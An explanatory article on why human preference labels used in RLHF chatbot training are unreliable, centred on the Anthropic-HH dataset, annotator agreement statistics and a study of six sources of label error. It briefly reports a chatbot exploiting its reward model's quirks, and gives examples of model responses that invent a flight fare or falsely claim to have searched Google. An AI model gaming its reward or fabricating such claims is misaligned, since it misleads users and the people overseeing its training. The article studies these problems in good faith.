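# Unreliable human preference labels in chatbot training: mistakes, contested preferences and poor response pairs

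## How preference comparisons are collected and used

After initial training on large amounts of text, a language model can predict how text continues, but it has no special tendency to answer a question well or to decline a dangerous request. To turn it into a chatbot, developers train it further on human judgements, often in the form of preference comparisons. Each comparison contains a prompt, two responses, and a record of which response a person, called the annotator, picked. Annotators are often crowdworkers from online platforms. The dataset lists the picked response as "chosen" and the other as "rejected", and training makes the chatbot more likely to write responses like the chosen one. Researchers call this approach reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

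The approach depends on annotators' picks, some of which are unreliable. An annotator can overlook a false claim or press the wrong button. Two careful annotators can pick differently because they want different things from an answer, without either being wrong. Sometimes both responses are unacceptable, and the chosen one is only less bad. Sometimes an annotator has no preference but must pick one to continue. The dataset records all of these cases the same way, as one chosen response and one rejected response, so it is not enough on its own to distinguish them.

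### From a pick to a training signal

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled the method up to modern neural networks, using simulated robots and Atari video games. Contractors watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and said which showed the better behaviour, usually within three to five seconds. One network learned to predict their choices, and its predictions served as the reward for a second network that controlled the robot or played the game. The method was attractive because people can recognise a good backflip even if they can't write a formula for one.

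The same holds for a good answer to a question. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used the method to make InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that follows instructions. Contractors first wrote sample answers for the model to imitate. They then ranked four to nine responses to the same prompt. OpenAI split each ranking into pairs (nine responses make 36) and used them to train a reward model, which is a language model with a new last layer that outputs a single number, the score, instead of text. Finally, the chatbot wrote responses to further prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty kept the chatbot from changing too much during this step.

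No person reads the responses in that last step, so the reward model's errors go uncorrected there. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic ran this step on about 506,000 prompts, 369,000 of them written by a language model. They also split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a chatbot against only one of the two reward models. Up to about 150,000 training samples, both reward models' scores showed similar improvement in the chatbot. After that, the reward model used to train the chatbot gave it higher scores than the other did, because the chatbot had begun to exploit that reward model's quirks.

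To get from picks to scores, developers need a rule that links the two. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses, and P is the predicted probability that an annotator picks A. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, then P = 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73. P depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 12 and 11 give the same probability. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

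Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded picks as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's pick. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator picked A and 1.31 if the annotator picked B. The strength with which a pair moves the scores equals the probability that the model gave to the other response, which is 0.27 if the annotator picked A and 0.73 if the annotator picked B. The unexpected pick therefore moves the scores nearly three times as much. This is useful when the annotator noticed something the scores didn't reflect, but it also gives more influence to an unexpected pick made by mistake.

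Direct preference optimization (DPO) leaves out the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the chatbot's own probabilities can play the part of the scores. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the chatbot in training gives to response y after prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) for the probability under the model it started from. The implied score is then

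r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

plus a term that depends on the prompt alone and cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The constant β sets how closely the chatbot must stay to its starting point. Put these scores into the Bradley-Terry formula and the chatbot can learn from the pairs directly, with no reinforcement learning. The assumptions about annotators stay the same, and so does the extra force of a surprising pick: Rafailov and colleagues weight each pair by how wrongly the chatbot currently orders it, and found that without this weighting the chatbot's output could degenerate.

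### What the formula assumes about people

In the Bradley-Terry model, every item has one underlying strength, and picks are "a noisy reflection" of these strengths, as Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts it. Applied to chatbots, this means each response has one score for everybody. If 70% of picks go to response A over response B, the formula gives a score gap of 0.85. The gap is the same whether every annotator wavers and would pick A seven times in ten, or 70% of annotators would always pick A and the other 30% would always pick B. In the second case, the disagreement comes entirely from two groups of people who want different things, not from noise.

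The scores also lie on a single scale, so the gaps between them must add up. If A scores 2 points above B and B scores 2 points above C, then A must score 4 points above C. A 2-point gap implies that people pick the higher-scoring response 88% of the time, and a 4-point gap implies 98%. Bai and colleagues doubted that people's choices follow this pattern and expected the real gap between A and C to be less than 4 points.

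The formula also makes too little allowance for carelessness. At a gap of 6 points, it predicts about one wrong pick in 400, but people misclick more often than that. Christiano and colleagues reasoned that people make some mistakes even on very easy pairs, so they assumed a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random. Under that assumption, the predicted probability that an annotator picks a given response never exceeds 95%, and the penalty for a wrong label at a gap of 6 falls from about 6 to about 3. Ouyang and colleagues and Rafailov and colleagues do not include such an allowance in their training formulas.

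### The making of Anthropic-HH

The main example below is Anthropic-HH, Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. Bai and colleagues collected the data by having crowdworkers chat with one of Anthropic's language models, usually one with 52 billion parameters. At each of the model's turns, the worker saw two responses, picked one, and continued the conversation from there. A conversation typically produced about four comparisons. The team reports about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness.

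Anthropic invited US-based workers with a "master" qualification on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform and found that roughly 20 of them had produced about 80% of the data. It reviewed how sophisticated and varied these workers' conversations were, kept a list of the workers it preferred, and added others from the platform Upwork. It never selected workers by the quality of their labels. Bai and colleagues conjectured that people who write well and hold interesting conversations also judge responses well, and writing was easier to spot-check than labels. Mechanical Turk workers went on to supply about 80% of the comparisons. They were paid by the task rather than by the hour, which the team acknowledges rewarded quicker conversations.

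Workers mostly decided for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. In the instructions for the helpfulness task, however, the researchers told them that lying isn't helpful, warned them about invented websites and statistics, and asked them to check specific factual claims. The researchers did not expect much checking, and they report that workers often preferred responses with broken web links, even though these are among the easiest falsehoods to catch.

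The interface also let workers say how strongly they preferred a response. Anthropic dropped every comparison with the weakest available preference, kept no ties, and gave the remaining comparisons equal weight, so moderate and overwhelming preferences were treated the same. The instructions told workers to choose a button near the middle when two responses were equally good or bad, "especially if both have serious problems". The filter should therefore have removed many pairs of bad responses where workers followed this advice, but it kept any pair for which they chose a stronger button.

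The harmlessness comparisons came from a different task, red teaming, in which workers tried to make the model misbehave and picked the *more* harmful of two responses. Bai and colleagues state this instruction several times. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, explain that they then trained the reward model to predict which response the workers had found *less* harmful. The chosen response in the harmlessness data is therefore the one the worker did not pick. The rule was meant to help red teamers find weaknesses, since seeing two responses per turn and continuing from the worse one gave them twice as many chances. It also steered conversations toward harm, which limited how good the responses in later turns could be.

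Anthropic also tried asking red teamers to choose the least harmful response, but some found it confusing to provoke bad behaviour and reward good behaviour at the same time, and this often led to errors in the data. A small group also did most of the red teaming, with about 50 of some 300 workers making roughly 80% of the attacks. Ganguli and colleagues chose not to define "harmful" because they considered it complex and subjective, so those 50 people applied their own definitions in much of this data.

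### How often annotators agree

Anthropic checked its labels only after collecting them. Its researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on around 63% of about 320 comparisons, a rate that Bai and colleagues at Anthropic call poor. OpenAI's contractors for InstructGPT agreed with each other 72.6% of the time.

Raw percentages flatter the annotators, because two people who toss coins over two options will still agree on half the pairs. Kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement above chance and divides it by the most that agreement could exceed chance:

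kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. With two equally likely answers, chance agreement is 0.5, so Anthropic's 63% agreement gives a kappa of (0.63 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.26.

| Who agreed with whom | Source | Agreement | Kappa, if chance is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic researchers with crowdworkers | Bai and colleagues | about 63% | 0.26 |
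| InstructGPT training annotators with each other | Ouyang and colleagues | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| InstructGPT held-out annotators with each other | Ouyang and colleagues | 77.3% | 0.55 |

The rows are not directly comparable. Anthropic measured agreement between its own staff and its crowdworkers, while OpenAI measured agreement among contractors who had the same written instructions and could skip unclear prompts. The 63% figure comes from 320 comparisons, so sampling error alone could move it by about five points either way, and Bai and colleagues suspected that they had drawn an unusually hard sample. OpenAI's held-out annotators agreed most without taking its screening test, so the test alone doesn't explain the higher figures.

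A 63% agreement rate is, by itself, very weak evidence of how many labels are mistakes. If every pair has a right answer and each person independently finds it about 75% of the time, two people will agree on about 63% of pairs. The rate is also 63% if nobody makes mistakes but people divide evenly on 74% of pairs because their tastes differ, and agree on the rest. It is the same if people have no preference on those 74% and choose at random. The terms used for these problems also overlap. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists "label noise" and "preference ambiguity" as separate problems, but its one-line account of noise is that annotators may "make mistakes or disagree".

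Anthropic's largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, although it was trained on crowdworkers' picks. Training on many people's picks averages out individual quirks, so some of the disagreement may have been individual error, though a slight difference on 320 comparisons is weak evidence. OpenAI divided its contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted 72.4% of the picks of contractors they had trained on and 69.6% of the picks of the group left out. Their predictions carried over fairly well to new contractors, but they missed more than a quarter of picks even among contractors they had trained on.

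Difficulty also lowers agreement. When Anthropic had workers review each other's conversations, those who raised harder topics got lower agreement scores, which is partly why the team stopped using agreement to measure a worker's quality. Better responses were also harder to tell apart. One reward model predicted 74% of choices between responses from Anthropic's earliest models, but 67% between responses from its latest models at the time. An agreement rate from 2022 therefore reflects the particular people, prompts and models involved, and does not carry over to annotation today.

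### Preference data since 2022

Developers now get many of their preference labels from AI models. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) keeps the old framework but replaces the probability that a person prefers a response with the probability that an AI model does. AI labels are far cheaper, and studies suggest that they can match human labels in tasks such as summarization and dialogue, but they reflect the labelling model's biases. Recent work therefore combines many AI labels with a few careful human ones. For mathematics and code, developers can often reward answers that pass a check instead of using preferences.

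Practice has moved far from Anthropic's light oversight, as *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows. The team gathered 40 million comparisons, mostly from public datasets. Human annotators verified a small "gold" portion under a strict protocol that required them to use a search engine for factual claims. AI models labelled much more data, using the human-labelled pairs as examples. The team kept 26 million comparisons and trained its reward models on them with the same Bradley-Terry formula.

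DPO has become widely popular, but Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) note in *When Data Is the Algorithm* that most frontier developers do not disclose their preference comparisons. They therefore examined five open datasets, which include both human and AI labels. In four of the five, an independent reward model scored the chosen response above the rejected one in only 70 to 80% of pairs. The reward model also makes errors, so its disagreements are not a count of mistaken labels, but newer datasets clearly still contain unreliable ones.

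This secrecy is one reason a dataset from 2022 is still useful. Anthropic-HH is public, large and built on human choices, and its makers described their procedure in unusual detail. AIKosh's *Anthropic HH-RLHF*, a page on an Indian government data portal last updated in August 2026, offers it under the permissive MIT licence for training and testing alignment methods. Researchers also use it to test methods of repairing labels. In *RLTHF* (2025), researchers had GPT-4o relabel the comparisons, then restored the original human labels for a targeted 6% of them. Chatbots trained on GPT-4o's labels alone had a win rate of 49.2%, against 55.7% for those trained on all the human labels. Chatbots trained on the mixture did better than both, even though its human labels came from the same dataset, and the researchers attributed this to noise and bias in the full set.

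## Six sources of unreliability found in Anthropic-HH

An agreement rate measures how often people pick the same response, but finding out why they differ requires rereading the comparisons. A team led by Min-Hsuan Yeh did this for a small part of Anthropic-HH and wrote up the results twice. The October 2024 version included an automatic check of the dataset's labels, a close rereading of 160 comparisons, and an experiment in cleaning the data. In *Position*, the version presented at the machine learning conference ICML, Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025) kept the rereading and made it part of a broader argument that alignment research neglects data.

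### Eight reward models vote on each label

The automatic check used eight publicly available reward models, each of which scored both responses in a comparison. A model agreed with the human label if it scored the chosen response higher than the rejected one. Only the order of the scores mattered, so a model that scored the rejected response slightly higher counted the same as one that scored it far higher. The team then sorted the labels into four groups by the number of models that agreed.

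| Models agreeing with the label | Share of labels | Approximate number of comparisons | Comparisons reread | Comparisons each reread one stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.11% | 12,000 | 40 | 300 |
| 1–3 | 18.66% | 31,600 | 40 | 790 |
| 4–7 | 37.16% | 62,900 | 40 | 1,570 |
| 8 | 37.07% | 62,800 | 40 | 1,570 |

*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) counts 169,352 comparisons in the public dataset. The numbers in the third and fifth columns are the team's percentages multiplied by that total.

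For 25.8% of the labels, fewer than half of the models agreed with the label. The models disagree with labels for many reasons and make errors of their own, so this figure is not an error rate. The group shares also imply that the models' average rate of agreement was between 58% and 77%. The low end assumes that each label in the 1–3 group had one model agreeing with it and each label in the 4–7 group had four, while the high end assumes three and seven. The 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers falls inside that range.

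The no-agreement group is much larger than chance would make it. If each model independently rejected 42% of labels, the highest average rate consistent with the group shares, all eight would reject the same label with probability 0.42^8, or about one time in 1,000. They actually did so 71 times in 1,000, so something about these comparisons led the models to reject the same labels. The crowdworker may have made a mistake that every model detected, or the models may share a preference that the crowdworker didn't have.

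### Rereading 160 comparisons

To find out which, the team drew 40 comparisons from each group, 160 in all, half from the helpfulness data and half from the harmlessness data. Three annotators from the team's lab judged every comparison. All three had experience with RLHF and knew the dataset well.

The new annotators could give four answers: the chosen response is better, the rejected response is better, both are good, or both are bad. Anthropic's crowdworkers always had to favour one side. The new annotators also wrote down their thoughts and the criteria they applied. Like the crowdworkers, they decided for themselves what counted as helpful or harmless.

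The majority answer became the new label, and a comparison was labeled "uncertain" if all three annotators gave different answers. Yeh and colleagues report that fewer than 5% ended up uncertain. In 25% of cases, the majority preferred the response that was originally rejected, and in another 25% the majority called both responses bad. The three annotators work in the same lab and know the material, but their agreement was only moderate, with a Fleiss's kappa (a version of kappa for more than two annotators) of 0.46.

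Neither 25% figure describes Anthropic-HH as a whole. The no-agreement group supplied a quarter of the sample but makes up only 7% of the dataset, so the sample overrepresents labels that were already suspect. About 40 of the 160 labels were overturned. The overturned share of the whole dataset would be about 7% if all of them came from the no-agreement group, and 25% if they came evenly from all four groups.

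The sample also overrepresents harmlessness comparisons, which make up half of it. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024), an independent audit of the dataset, reports that around 73% of the full dataset is helpfulness data. Crowdworkers on the harmlessness task judged only harm, whereas Yeh's annotators judged which response was better in terms of both harmlessness and helpfulness. An annotator who prefers a useful but slightly risky answer to a safe but useless one will overturn the crowdworker's label, even if the crowdworker answered the original question correctly.

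### From the annotators' notes to six sources

The researchers then went through the comparisons that had caused trouble: those where the annotators preferred the rejected response, those where they called both responses bad, and those where they disagreed with each other. Using the annotators' notes, they gave each comparison a code, which is a short description of what went wrong, and grouped related codes into six themes. Social scientists call this procedure thematic analysis. The six themes are the study's sources of unreliability:

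1. Mislabelling: the crowdworker picked the wrong response by mistake.
2. High subjectivity: the prompt has no single best answer, or gives too little context to find one, as when someone asks for a film recommendation.
3. Different criteria: annotators look for different qualities, such as a short answer or a detailed one.
4. Different thresholds: annotators look for the same quality but disagree about how much of it is enough, or how much harm is too much.
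5. Harmful suggestions in both responses: each contains toxic language or encourages something illegal or dangerous.
6. Misinformation or irrelevance in both responses: each is false, invented or off topic.

Mislabelling produces mistaken labels, which the annotator would withdraw on a careful second look, or which the facts or the instructions contradict. Subjectivity, criteria and thresholds produce contested preferences, on which careful and informed people differ. Harmful suggestions or misinformation in both responses make a both-bad pair, in which neither response is acceptable. The scheme has no separate category for non-attitudes, the answers of people who hold no real preference. The closest is a code for pairs of greetings or goodbyes, since few people have a settled view on which of two goodbyes is better. The researchers filed this code under subjectivity.

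Some of the sources are hard to tell apart. The researchers coded a disagreement as a difference in criteria when one response was incomplete and the other contained misinformation, and as a difference in thresholds when annotators varied in how much off-topic material they tolerated. But an annotator may tolerate an off-topic answer because some other quality matters more to them, which would be a difference in criteria.

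The rule for mislabelling has a bigger weakness. The researchers counted a comparison as mislabelled if an annotator noted an error or if the annotators left the notes blank, on the assumption that blank notes usually meant the mistake was obvious. That may be true of most blank notes, but people also leave a field blank when they are tired or can't explain their choice, and the rule would count those cases as crowdworkers' mistakes.

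For two kinds of comparison, the sources divide as follows:

| Source | Low agreement among the new annotators | Both responses bad |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabelling | 2% | 0% |
| High subjectivity | 28% | 0% |
| Different criteria | 29% | 25% |
| Different thresholds | 37% | 0% |
| Harmful suggestions in both | 0% | 39% |
| Misinformation or irrelevance in both | 4% | 36% |

The October 2024 version includes a third kind of comparison, in which no reward model agreed with the crowdworker and the new annotators overturned the label. Mislabelling accounts for 64% of these.

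Mistakes therefore seem to be concentrated in one kind of comparison and nearly absent from the other two. This is partly because of how the researchers sorted the comparisons. If a crowdworker made an obvious mistake, three careful readers will tend to agree about it, so the comparison won't be in the low-agreement group. And if both responses are bad, no pick would have been right, so it makes little sense to call the original pick a mistake. The 2% and the 0% would be low in almost any dataset sorted this way.

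Subjectivity, criteria and thresholds account for 94% of the low-agreement comparisons, so the researchers rarely attributed disagreement between these annotators to carelessness. Thresholds are the largest source, at 37%. Here annotators may agree about what a good answer looks like, and even about which response is closer to it, but one calls the better response good enough and another calls both bad. Crowdworkers who had to pick a side might have shown less disagreement in these cases, since the four-answer format lets people express a difference that a forced choice hides.

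The both-bad column mixes two kinds of category. Harm (39%) and misinformation or irrelevance (36%) describe what is wrong with the responses, while different criteria (25%) describes how people judge them. A majority of annotators chose "both are bad" for each of these comparisons, so they mostly agreed even where the researchers attributed the problem to different criteria. The percentages also rest on only about 40 comparisons. Each comparison accounts for around 2.5 points, so harm and misinformation differ by about one comparison.

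Chehbouni and colleagues provide better evidence that bad pairs are common in the harmlessness data. They read 4,200 chosen responses from it and judged 43.7% of them harmful. They say crowdworkers favoured these responses only because the alternatives were worse. Like Yeh's team, they annotated the data themselves, but their sample was random and more than fifty times as large as Yeh's 80 harmlessness comparisons.

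### What the 64% figure measures

The researchers took the 40 comparisons on which no reward model agreed with the crowdworker and kept those where the new annotators also overturned the label. They coded 64% of these as mislabelling, so the figure applies only to labels that had already failed two checks.

It does not mean that 64% of all mistakes are in the no-agreement group. The October 2024 version does put it that way later in its text, but its own table doesn't support the claim. The two statements reverse the condition:

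P(mislabelled | no model agrees and annotators overturn the label) = 0.64

P(no model agrees | mislabelled) = unknown

Out of every 10,000 comparisons, about 711 are in the no-agreement group. If 64% of those are mistakes, which is a generous assumption, the group contains 455 mistakes. Even with that 64% fixed, the group's share of all mistakes depends on the error rate in the other 9,289 comparisons. If 3% of those are mislabelled, they add 279 mistakes, and the no-agreement group holds 62% of the total. If 10% are mislabelled, they add 929, and the group's share falls to 33%.

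The difference matters for repairing the dataset, because the mistaken reading implies that correcting the no-agreement group would fix nearly two thirds of the problem. Yeh and Li acknowledge that they can't measure recall (the share of all mistakes that a method finds) for the cleaning methods they tested, because there is no ground truth for which preference labels are correct. They can't measure the rate of false alarms either.

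It's also tempting to multiply. The no-agreement group is 7.11% of the dataset, 64% of 7.11% is about 4.6%, and so perhaps 4.6% of Anthropic-HH is mislabelled. But the real error rate is a sum over all four groups:

error rate = 0.0711 × m₀ + 0.1866 × m₁ + 0.3716 × m₂ + 0.3707 × m₃

Here m₀ is the share of mislabelled comparisons in the no-agreement group, m₁ the share in the group where one to three models agree, and so on. Getting 4.6% requires setting m₀ to 0.64 and the other three shares to zero, and neither step is justified.

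The value for m₀ is probably too high, because the 64% applies only to the labels that the annotators overturned. They may have upheld some labels in the group, and others may belong to pairs in which both responses were bad. If the annotators overturned half of the 40 labels and the rest contained no mistakes, m₀ would be 0.32 and the group would contribute 2.3 points to the error rate instead of 4.6.

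The zeros are certainly too low. The other three groups hold 93% of the dataset, and eight reward models can't be expected to catch every mistake in them. If only 5% of those labels are mistakes, they add another 4.6 percentage points. With both corrections the total would be 6.9%, and with different assumptions it could be 3% or 12%. The 4.6% estimate is neither a lower nor an upper bound, because one error raises it and the other lowers it.

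Yeh and Li later found more direct evidence that the number of labels reward models reject is a poor estimate of the number of mistakes. They ran six models on HelpSteer2, another preference dataset, and read 50 of the comparisons where most of the models disagreed with the label. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a vague question, that led to generic or invented responses. Some of the rejected labels were correct.

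### How far 160 comparisons can go

Even when read properly, the 64% figure is imprecise because it comes from at most 40 comparisons. With all 40, the 95% margin of error would be about 15 points either way, and with 25 it would be about 19. The mislabelling rate in the no-agreement group could therefore be quite different even if every coding decision was right.

The annotators reread equal numbers of comparisons from each group, so the largest group was sampled most thinly. In that group, all eight reward models agreed with the crowdworker, and each of the 40 comparisons reread represents about 1,570 others. Even if the annotators had found no mistakes among those 40, the true rate in the group could still be as high as 7%, or some 4,500 mistaken labels. Sampling equally from each group is a sensible way to collect examples of what goes wrong, which the team wanted, but a poor way to measure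 how often each problem occurs.

Three annotators from one lab are also a narrow panel. They share a field and probably many assumptions about what a good chatbot does, so a more varied panel might have disagreed more and produced more contested preferences. Their familiarity with the dataset helps them spot errors, but they may also have known what kinds of error to expect. The researchers then did the coding themselves, so the same team invented the categories and decided what belonged in each.

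All of the comparisons also come from one dataset, with responses from chatbots of 2022 or earlier. A quarter of the reread pairs had two bad responses. Stronger models should produce fewer of those, but they don't remove subjectivity, which depends on what people ask. The six sources could therefore easily appear in very different proportions in newer data.

For the 2025 version, Yeh and colleagues kept all six sources but left out the committee analysis and the cleaning experiment, apart from a short mention of the earlier results. They also dropped the comparisons that no model agreed with, along with the 64% figure. The remaining table covers only low agreement and both-bad pairs, where mislabelling stands at 2% and 0%. The team still describes human error as a significant source of unreliability, but the only support for that claim in this version is the 25% of labels that the annotators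 overturned. Overturned labels are not always mistakes. Even among those that every reward model had rejected, the researchers attributed more than a third to other causes.

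## What counts as a mistaken judgement

A preference label is mistaken if it fails any one of three standards: the annotator's own judgement on a careful second look, the task's instructions or the facts. A label can meet one of these standards and fail another.

### Three standards and one plane ticket

Anthropic's instructions to its crowdworkers, which Bai and colleagues reproduce, include an example in which a user asks how much flights from Dallas to Atlanta cost. In one response, the model quotes $317 for October 8th. In another, it says that it can't search the internet and so can't help. Anthropic called the $317 answer "a terrible response", because the model had no access to fares and didn't know when the user wanted to fly, and told workers never to reward such behaviour. A worker who picks that answer anyway is a good test case for what counts as a mistaken judgement.

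| What happens | Second look | Instructions | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fare happens to be $317, and the worker is still happy with the pick | No mistake | Mistake | No mistake |
| The fare is $480, but the worker doesn't check and is still happy with the pick | No mistake | Mistake | Mistake |
| The fare happens to be $317, but the worker rereads the answer and realises the model was guessing | Mistake | Mistake | No mistake |

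The choice of standard affects which mistakes a check will find. Asking the worker again would catch only the last case, and looking up the fare would catch only the middle one.

Each standard also has limits. A second look has to mean the same person rereading the same text with enough time. If it included any amount of research, it would become a fact check. The second look is also usually hypothetical. For example, the people who reread Anthropic-HH were not the people who had labelled it. Some people also change their answers for no good reason, which is a separate problem.

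A preference label ranks two responses, and a response with one wrong date can still be the better one. A factual error makes the label mistaken only if it matters enough to reverse the ranking, and people who agree on the facts can still disagree about whether it does.

Anthropic's instructions are a less reliable standard for identifying mistakes than they seem, because a worker could break a rule without having seen it. Basic instructions appeared in a pop-up window, but workers had to open a separate page to see the flight example and the detailed warnings. Partway through the project, Anthropic also sent advanced suggestions over Slack to its select workers, a group of about 30. One suggestion was to treat factual inaccuracy as harmful when red teaming.

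### Date ideas and a funeral

The October 2024 version of *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) describes mislabelling as a clear, identifiable mistake and gives examples in full. In one, a user is talking to the model about dates. The model mentions games such as Scrabble and poker, and the user replies that board games are a great idea and asks, "Are there any others you'd recommend?" In the chosen response, the model claims to be an expert on board games and offers to help create a custom one. In the rejected response, it suggests dancing, hiking, cooking together and taking a class.

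"Others" could mean other activities or other board games. The study's main text paraphrases the question as one about activities, which hides the ambiguity. The longer explanation in its appendix covers both meanings, noting that the chosen response names neither another activity nor another game. The rejected response repeats some earlier suggestions, but it answers one of the two possible questions.

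Some doubt remains because Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote the questions themselves, so this worker knew what "others" meant. Someone who wanted a game might have preferred the offer to invent one over a list of outings. But that reading is strained because the response recommends nothing. The worker would probably withdraw the pick on a second look, which makes this about as clear a mistake as preference data contains.

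The funeral example is harder. A user says that a friend has lost a family member and asks how best to organise a funeral. The chosen response is one sentence: "You probably want to contact an appropriate human funeral service provider." The rejected response advises finding out whether the friend has already chosen a church or funeral home, respecting the friend's wishes, and offering to help instead of making the decisions. Yeh and colleagues coded the label as a mistake because the rejected response is more respectful and going straight to a provider could damage the friendship.

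None of the three standards clearly supports that verdict. Neither response contradicts the facts, and funeral providers do organise funerals. Anthropic's instructions can support either pick. Under them, helping with a difficult personal situation might involve empathy, which favours the rejected response. They also call for concise answers to practical questions and for encouraging people to seek expert advice on sensitive ones, both of which favour the chosen response. On a second look, a worker who wanted to know whom to call could still keep the same pick.

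The funeral label is better treated as a contested preference than as a mistake, unless the original worker would take it back. One person wants a short practical answer and another wants tact. Most people would probably prefer the rejected response, which is more thoughtful and more useful to someone who hasn't yet spoken to the friend, but disagreeing with the majority doesn't make a label mistaken. If it did, every minority preference would be an error and no preference could be contested.

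### How mistakes happen

The simplest mistake is a slip, where the annotator presses a button they didn't mean to press. Anthropic's design made one kind of slip easy, because the red-teaming screen looked very similar to the helpfulness screen but asked for the *more* harmful response. Anthropic frequently invited red teamers to switch to helpfulness work because the red-teaming content could be upsetting. A worker who switched and forgot that the scale had reversed would record the opposite of what they meant. Anthropic's filter would not reliably remove these slips, since it dropped only the weakest preferences and a worker can mark a reversed choice as a strong preference.

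An annotator who reads carelessly presses the intended button but has missed something in the text. The date-ideas label could be an example, since a worker who skimmed the responses might have seen "board games" in the chosen one and assumed it was on topic. It could equally be a slip, and the dataset doesn't record why the worker picked that response.

An annotator can also read carefully but misunderstand the task or the system. A worker who missed Anthropic's warning about invented websites might take a web link as a sign that the model had looked something up. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) studies beliefs about a system's abilities outside chatbots. In its example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. Someone who believes that the car drives perfectly will prefer the cliff road, but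 training an imperfect car on that preference would be dangerous. In the paper's experiment, changing participants' beliefs about what a system could do changed their preferences.

Finally, the annotator may understand the task but lack the knowledge or time to judge. Rereading won't help someone who doesn't know the subject. The workshop abstract *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* proposes adjusting the Bradley-Terry formula for how well an annotator's pick is likely to match what they really value. In its tests, the resulting reward models gave more weight to factual accuracy.

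Time pressure does less harm when the comparison is easy. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025), crowdworkers had 30 to 60 seconds to compare two answers to everyday instructions. The training results most resembled the team's simulations with reliable comparisons, which suggests that the workers still judged fairly well. On harder tasks, the team expects errors to come from faulty reasoning and social biases. Such errors tend to be systematic, so methods designed for random label errors may not fix them.

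### Random and systematic mistakes

Random mistakes, which are as likely to favour one kind of response as another, weaken what a reward model learns. When mistakes are systematic and favour the same kind of response each time, the model learns to score that kind too highly.

Suppose that annotators who never slipped would pick response A over response B with probability p, and that accidents reverse a share e of all picks. The share of recorded picks for A is then

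p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

If p is 0.9 and e is 0.1, A gets 82% of the recorded picks instead of 90%, and the score gap under the Bradley-Terry formula falls from 2.2 to 1.5. Random mistakes therefore make the gap too small, but A still scores higher as long as mistakes reverse fewer than half of the picks.

Mistaken labels can cancel out only when a comparison has many labels. Anthropic-HH has only one per comparison, so no other label on the same comparison can offset a mistake. The reward model has to learn the right preference from similar comparisons, and there may be few of these on an unusual topic.

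More data does not correct systematic mistakes. If annotators tend to pick responses with web links whether or not the links work, ten times as many comparisons will only reinforce the reward model's bias toward links. Careless reading can also be systematic, because people who skim still judge by features such as length or a confident tone. And one annotator's misunderstanding can affect a large part of a dataset when a few people produce most of the labels, as about 20 did for Anthropic-HH.

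Majority voting gives a way to measure how far mistakes are shared. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had 475 crowdworkers judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate, using online research. There were 1,918 sentences, with an average of 5.5 ratings each. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time. If every rater had a 75% chance of being right on every sentence, independently of the others, a majority of five would be right with probability

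10(0.75)³(0.25)² + 5(0.75)⁴(0.25) + (0.75)⁵ ≈ 0.90

The actual majority was right 80.6% of the time. Voting removed about a fifth of the errors, but would have removed almost three fifths if the raters had made their errors independently. The raters were therefore often wrong about the same sentences, presumably because some falsehoods are hard for almost everyone to catch. Adding raters makes the wrong answer more likely to win on a sentence that most people misjudge.

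Raters from the same pool improved with practice and were right 82.7% of the time in a later round. Help from an AI model could introduce a new shared error. When the model was wrong, raters who saw its verdict and reasoning did worse than those who worked alone.

### Falsehoods that annotators miss

Bai and colleagues noticed that their workers tended to prefer responses with broken web links, which is a systematic mistake of this kind. Under the detailed instructions, workers were to view any link "with great suspicion". A worker who prefers a response because of a fake link therefore breaks the instructions and relies on a falsehood, but won't catch the mistake on a second look without clicking the link.

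Anthropic's reward models had a similar weakness. They picked the better response in 86% of a separate set of test comparisons, but were confidently wrong about three. In each of these, the better response admitted ignorance and the worse one was well written but subtly false or misleading. The worst error concerned a question about how US presidential elections work. The better response said it didn't know and suggested Google. The worse one claimed to have searched Google and gave a fluent account of the Electoral College, with 270 electors in total and 250 needed to win. The correct figures are 538 and 270.

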